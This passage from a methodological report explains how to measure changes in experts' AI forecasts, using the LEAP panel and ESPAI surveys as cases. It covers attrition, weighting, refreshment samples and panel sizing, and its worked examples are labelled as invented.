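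The evidence that forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 is fairly strong, because the forecasts for HLMI, full automation, all four named occupations and most tasks moved in that direction, even though the questions differed greatly. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI forecast moved slightly earlier but the full automation forecast moved much later, so a reader could reach opposite conclusions depending on which question they chose.

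### What fresh samples cannot show about individuals

A change in the average does not show how many people changed their minds. If all 100 researchers in a field expect HLMI in 2060, and their average date in the next wave is 2047, any of the following could have happened.

| What happened | Forecasts in the second wave |
|---|---|
| Everyone moved 13 years earlier | 100 people say 2047 |
| Half moved 26 years earlier and half did not move | 50 say 2034, 50 say 2060 |
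| 70 moved 25 years earlier and 30 moved 15 years later | 70 say 2035, 30 say 2075 |
| Nobody moved, but newcomers who expect 2034 replaced half the field | 50 say 2034, 50 say 2060 |

Looking at the full range of answers instead of the average would rule out some of these cases. It could not distinguish the second case from the last, because the answers are identical even though half the researchers changed their minds in one case and nobody did in the other.

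Analysts can learn more by comparing people who entered the field at about the same time. If 2022 respondents who began their doctorates before 2018 gave later dates than 2023 respondents from the same cohort, newcomers could not explain the difference. Some members of the cohort would have left the field between the surveys, and different members might reply, but the two samples would come from nearly the same group of people.

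Turnover probably explains little of the 2023 drop. Fifteen months is too short for newcomers to replace most of the field, and the 2023 forecasts did not differ significantly by how long respondents had worked in it.

Even a cohort comparison shows only the average change within the cohort. It cannot show whether the researchers whose forecasts changed most had started out as sceptics, had begun using the new models in their work, or kept their new forecasts a year later. To answer those questions, the organisers need repeated forecasts from the same people.

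## Running a standing panel: keeping members and replacing those who leave

LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, is the main current attempt to follow the same AI experts over time. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (November 2025), the institute planned to survey the panel roughly every month for another three years. Each survey has five or six forecasting questions and asks for written reasons. Some questions appear only once, while others are due to return about once a year.

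### Recruiting and paying the members

The institute began with a list of 1,773 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. To get enough members, it later extended the list to 4,013 names. The paper gives no acceptance rate, but 280 people on the longer list (7%) completed at least one survey.

| Group | People on the list | Completed a survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
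| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The paper's headline figure of 339 experts counts everyone who completed at least one of the first three waves, so it overstates how many answered a typical wave. Referrals may explain part of the gap between 280 and 339. The institute let people it had invited recommend others, which led to 172 more invitations. It asked them to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which was a sensible way to avoid filling the panel with like-minded friends.

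Those who joined differed from those on the original list. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people worried about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute corrects for this by **raking**, which adjusts the weights for one trait after another until the sample roughly matches the list on all of them. Weighting brought the two shares to 12% and 16%, and the median forecasts barely changed. The correction still assumes that the few laboratory employees who joined have similar views to those who did not.

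Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of 12 surveys, or about $167 per survey, and can win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so the basic payment comes to about $227 an hour. At $167 each, the 277 experts who answered wave 2 earned about $46,000 in total, almost half of what the 2023 ESPAI paid all its respondents.

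### How many experts answer each wave

| Wave | Dates | Experts who answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summer 2025 | At most 339 |
| 2 | 18 August to 15 September 2025 | 277 |
| 3 | Autumn 2025 | About 263 |
| 8 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | At least 204 |

Only the 277 is a published count, from the Forecasting Research Institute's report on wave 2. The wave 3 figure is calculated from the percentage falls the working paper gives for each group, which range from 1.7% among economists to 7.2% among policy researchers. The wave 8 minimum comes from the number of people who answered both that wave and the first.

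The working paper also describes a 23% drop in "expert completions" between waves 1 and 2. That figure seems to include superforecasters and the public, because a 23% drop to the 277 experts in wave 2 would require 360 experts in wave 1 (277 / 0.77), and only 339 ever took part. Among experts, the drop was at most 18%.

Later announcements give less information about participation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), on wave 9, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on wave 10, give the dates of each wave but not the number of people who answered. The dates show that the panel has kept close to its schedule. Wave 10 opened 302 days after wave 2, an average of 38 days per wave.

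Even a complete series of counts would not show all the turnover. The fall from 277 experts to 263 could mean that 14 people stopped answering, or that 40 stopped and 26 others joined or came back. A better report would give the number of people who returned from the previous wave, skipped it, left for good or answered for the first time.

The working paper identifies attrition as a possible source of bias and includes a commitment to monitor it. Its account of recruitment gives no rule for replacing members who leave, but it does describe extra invitations where response rates were low. For example, each think tank with a response rate of 10% or less became eligible for another 20 invitations. Extra invitations bring in more members from such organisations, but those members are still the unusual minority who agreed to join.

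### The repeated question in wave 8

In wave 8, LEAP repeated a question from wave 1 for the first time. It asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

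Respondents divide 100% among the levels. Someone who gives 30% to level 7, 50% to level 8 and 20% to level 9 has an expected level of

0.3 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.9.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports these average expected levels:

| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

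The changes for experts and superforecasters compare answers from the 264 people in those two groups who completed both waves. The announcement does not give a separate count for each group, but the panel started with 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 were experts. It also doesn't make clear whether the public's averages include only people who answered both times.

The matched answers also show individual changes that don't appear in the averages. Of the participants, 15% raised their expected level by more than one point, 11% lowered it by more than one point, and 74% stayed within a point of their first answer. Among the matched experts, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

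The institute gives no margin of error for these changes, but the percentages allow a rough estimate. If individual changes follow a normal distribution, having 15% above +1 and 11% below −1 implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. With 204 experts, the standard error would be 0.9 / √204 = 0.06, and the 95% interval for the experts' change would run from about 0.08 to 0.32. The rise is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small on a scale where electricity and agriculture are a full point apart.

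The announcement does not describe the people who answered wave 1 but not wave 8, which limits what readers can conclude about the original panel. If all 339 experts had answered wave 1 and only 204 had answered again, the other 135 would cancel the rise if their expected levels had fallen by an average of

204 × 0.20 / 135 = 0.30 points.

A fall that large among the leavers would be surprising when the answers of those who stayed rose, but the published figures cannot rule it out. Comparing the two groups' wave 1 answers and asking some of the leavers this one question again would both help.

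In the published figures, experts gave AI an average 32% chance of reaching at least level 9 in wave 1 and 35% in wave 8. Each average includes everyone who answered that wave, so the three-point rise combines changes of opinion with changes in who took part.

### Averages over a changing membership

The Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked American forecasters about inflation, growth and unemployment every quarter since 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990. Members join, skip quarters and leave, which can shift the average or median forecast, but newspapers and researchers often treat such a shift as a change in forecasters' expectations.

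In *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts by a Panel of Changing Composition* (2011), Joseph Engelberg, Charles Manski and Jared Williams argued that when a panel's membership changes, a change in its aggregate forecast mixes revisions by individual forecasters with the effect of the new membership. They recommended following individual members' forecasts instead.

The invented inflation forecasts below show how misleading the average can be.

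| Forecaster | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| B | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| C | 4.0% | Left |
| D | Not yet a member | 1.5% |
| Average | 3.0% | 2.5% |

The average forecast fell by half a point, even though both people who answered twice raised theirs by half a point. A reader who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that people had lowered their forecasts.

Following A and B solves only part of the problem, because C might have cut their forecast sharply. Suppose C's second forecast would have been somewhere between 1% and 6%. The average change for the original three members would then lie between

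(0.5 + 0.5 − 3.0) / 3 = −0.67 and (0.5 + 0.5 + 2.0) / 3 = +1.0 points.

With a third of the panel missing, the analyst can't be sure of even the direction of change without assuming something about C. Such bounds are usually too wide to serve as a headline result, but they show how much of a published change depends on assumptions about the people who left.

The Philadelphia Fed publishes individual forecasts under identification numbers instead of names, so outside researchers can match them across quarters. An AI panel could do the same, but it would have to remove identifying details. In a panel of 300 prominent experts, someone's employer, field and career length may be enough to reveal who they are.

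Groups within a panel can also change without anyone leaving. LEAP assigns new members to a category by their current employer, so a computer scientist who has moved from a university to an AI company counts as industry. If organisers updated these categories in every wave, a member who changed jobs could alter the averages of both groups even if nobody changed a forecast. Organisers should use each person's category at entry when measuring change, and record later moves separately.

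### Keeping the members a panel already has

Organisers can prevent some attrition with little effort. At the first wave, they can ask members for permission to contact them again and to link their answers over time. They can also collect a personal email address and a researcher identifier, such as an ORCID number, that stays the same when someone changes university. The 2019 recontact lacked this preparation and had to rely on contact details that were at least three years old.

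Linking each member's answers across surveys creates a privacy risk, since a leak could expose what employees think of their company's technology. Organisers usually keep names and answers in separate files, connected by a code. This takes some administration, and a few people will still refuse to join a survey that is not anonymous.

Panel organisers also need to decide whether a member's identification number stays with the person or the firm when the member changes employer. The people who run the Survey of Professional Forecasters have faced this choice. In a study of individual opinion, the number needs to stay with the person, because otherwise two people's forecasts may look like one person changing their mind.

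Frequent surveys help keep addresses current. LEAP's organisers can discover a dead address within weeks, while organisers who return to a panel after three years may find that hundreds of addresses no longer work. Organisers of an annual survey can get some of this benefit by sending a short summary of results every few months and looking up a new address for anyone whose message bounces.

The disadvantage of frequent surveys is the time they take. Twelve LEAP surveys at 44 minutes each take almost nine hours a year, which may be one reason so few of the people on the list joined. At least 60% of the experts who answered wave 1 also answered wave 8, nine months later, while only 24% of the 2016 respondents replied in 2019, after a gap more than three times as long. The two projects' retention is much closer when measured as a share of everyone on the original invitation lists. LEAP's 204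 or more repeat experts are about 5% of the people it listed or invited through referrals, and the 49 matched pairs were 3% of the people invited in 2016.

Large panels of the public show the same contrast between recruiting members and keeping them. In recent surveys of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, about nine in ten invited members responded, but the cumulative response rate, which also counts people who never joined or who left earlier, is only about 3%. A panel can therefore have a high response rate in its latest wave even though its members are a small and possibly unusual part of the original sample.

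Paying members seems likely to help keep them, but LEAP's figures don't test this. Superforecasters receive half as much per survey as experts and spend about twice as long on it, yet 58 of the 60 answered wave 2. They had already shown in long tournaments that they like forecasting, so their retention is weak evidence of what busy researchers would do for the same money. Organisers could learn more by offering a random half of the members a bonus for completing the year and comparing how many stay in each half.

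A panel can also lose many members and still represent its population fairly well. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American families since 1968, had lost about half its original members by 1989, an average of 3.2% a year (1 − 0.5^(1/21)). John Fitzgerald, Peter Gottschalk and Robert Moffitt found in 1998 that poorer people and those with unstable earnings were more likely to leave, yet the panel had remained roughly representative. This is encouraging evidence about income and family life, but it does not rule out attrition linked to changes of opinion about AI.

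### Weighting the people who stay

**Attrition weights** work like the weights for non-response, with each person's estimated probability of staying in place of the probability of replying.

Suppose a panel starts with 200 academics and 100 company researchers. By the second wave, 150 academics and 40 company researchers remain, so the weights are 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 and 1 / 0.40 = 2.5. The remaining academics now expect HLMI two years earlier than before, and the remaining company researchers six years earlier. The unweighted average change is

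(150 × 2 + 40 × 6) / 190 = 2.8 years,

and the weighted one is

(200 × 2 + 100 × 6) / 300 = 3.3 years.

The weighting reduces the effective sample slightly, from 190 people to about 174. Unlike those running a one-off survey, a panel's organisers know everyone's first forecast as well as their job. They can include that forecast in the model of who stays, to correct for sceptics leaving more often than optimists. But weights based on the first wave cannot correct for people leaving because their views changed afterwards.

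### Adding new members

A **refreshment sample** is a group of new members recruited after a panel has begun. It restores the number of respondents but not the lost matched pairs, since new members have no earlier answers. If a panel loses 100 people and recruits 100 similar ones, the organisers still have 100 fewer people whose opinions they can track from the start.

New members can, however, give information about those who left. Suppose 400 researchers first expected to wait an average of 25 years for HLMI. By the second wave, 240 remain, and their average wait is 24 years. The organisers then recruit 200 people at random from the original list, and these people give an average of 21 years. If they represent the whole original panel, the average L among the 160 who left must satisfy

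0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × L = 21,

which gives L = 16.5 years. If the leavers had also started at 25 years, they would have shortened their expected wait by 8.5 years while the others shortened theirs by one. This is exactly the kind of attrition that first-wave answers cannot reveal.

The estimate is imprecise. With a standard deviation of 20 years for individual answers, the 95% margin of error around 16.5 is about eight years. The method is also valid only if the new recruits are as typical of the list as the original ones were, and if being on the panel has not changed the answers of those who stayed.

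A new sample from the original list helps to measure attrition, while a sample from a current list brings in people who have entered the field since the original was compiled. An organiser who wants to do both should record which list each new member came from and publish the continuing members' forecasts separately.

**Rotation** replaces panel members on a planned schedule. The Current Population Survey, the source of the American unemployment rate, interviews each household for four months, pauses for eight and then interviews it for another four. About three-quarters of the sample is therefore the same from one month to the next, and about half is the same a year later.

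A panel of 400 AI experts could give its members four-year terms and replace a quarter of them each year. If nobody left early, the answers of 300 people could be compared after one year, 200 after two and 100 after three. Experts might agree more readily to a fixed term than to an open-ended one, and the panel would keep gaining newcomers to the field. But nobody's forecasts could be followed for longer than four years, which is a serious drawback when the forecasts concern events that may be decades away.

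New members are a particular problem for LEAP because the panel's own votes decide how some questions resolve. In wave 8, members forecast when more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. Replacing cautious members with enthusiastic ones could bring that date forward even if the technology stayed the same. The institute could avoid this by saying in advance whose votes will count.

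### A fresh sample alongside the panel

Taking part in LEAP could strongly affect members' later answers, an effect called panel conditioning. The institute gives members background information and past data with every question, and plans to tell them how accurate their earlier forecasts were. This may well make them better forecasters but less typical of their colleagues.

Organisers can measure how panel membership affects answers by putting the same questions to a **parallel fresh sample**, a separate group that answers only once. If members' forecasts have shifted by three years since the last wave, but those of two successive fresh samples differ by one year, part of the members' shift may come from belonging to the panel. This requires a second survey with its own invitations, payments and non-response.

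Existing surveys cannot yet replace this control group. LEAP's median expert in wave 8 expected AGI in 2050, close to the 2023 ESPAI's date of 2047 for HLMI, but the questions differ in almost every respect. LEAP's definition covers only mainly non-physical occupations and allows the system to cost up to five times as much as human labour. Its 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Putting one identically worded question in both surveys would be an easy improvement, since it would let researchers compare LEAP's computer scientists with conference authors who are not on the panel.

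### Working out how many people to recruit

Organisers should plan a panel backwards, starting with the number of matched pairs they will need at the end. Suppose the formula for the minimum detectable change shows that they need 160 pairs to compare forecasts made three years apart. They expect 85% of members to stay each year, 90% of remaining members to answer the final wave, and 90% of those people to have given usable forecasts both times. The number to recruit is

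160 / (0.85³ × 0.90 × 0.90) = 322.

| Stage | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs wanted | | 160 |
| People who answer the final wave | 160 / 0.90 | 178 |
| Members remaining after three years | 178 / 0.90 | 198 |
| Members to recruit | 198 / 0.85³ | 322 |
| Invitations that must arrive, if 7% accept | 322 / 0.07 | 4,600 |
| Names needed, if 92% have a working address | 4,600 / 0.92 | 5,000 |

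Everyone needs to answer the question in the first wave. If the organisers ask only a random half of the panel, as one-off surveys often do to save time, all the figures from recruitment onwards double.

The result is sensitive to annual retention, because the losses compound.

| Members who stay each year | Members to recruit | Invitations that must arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 468 | 6,700 |
| 85% | 322 | 4,600 |
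| 95% | 230 | 3,300 |

Even if all the assumptions are right, recruiting 322 people gives only about an even chance of ending with at least 160 pairs, because the number of pairs will vary randomly. Recruiting about 350 raises that chance to around 95%. The larger panel still offers little protection if the retention estimate is wrong, so organisers should recalculate after the first year, while they can still spend more on keeping people.

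The organisers also need to decide which comparisons they want to make. To follow academics, company researchers, economists and policy researchers separately with 160 pairs each, they would need almost 1,300 members and more than 18,000 invitations. LEAP's wave 2 had 57 to 97 experts in each of its four groups, so it can detect changes among experts as a whole much more easily than differences in how the groups changed.

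If the panel of 322 were surveyed once a year and members were paid $100 per survey, the first wave and three later ones would cost about $96,000 in payments, slightly less than the 2023 ESPAI. A monthly panel of the same size at LEAP's rates would cost up to $644,000 in its first year. The monthly panel would collect far more forecasts and show changes in opinion much sooner. For organisers who only want to know whether experts have changed their minds after three years, the annual panel is much better value, provided they keep in touch with its members between surveys.
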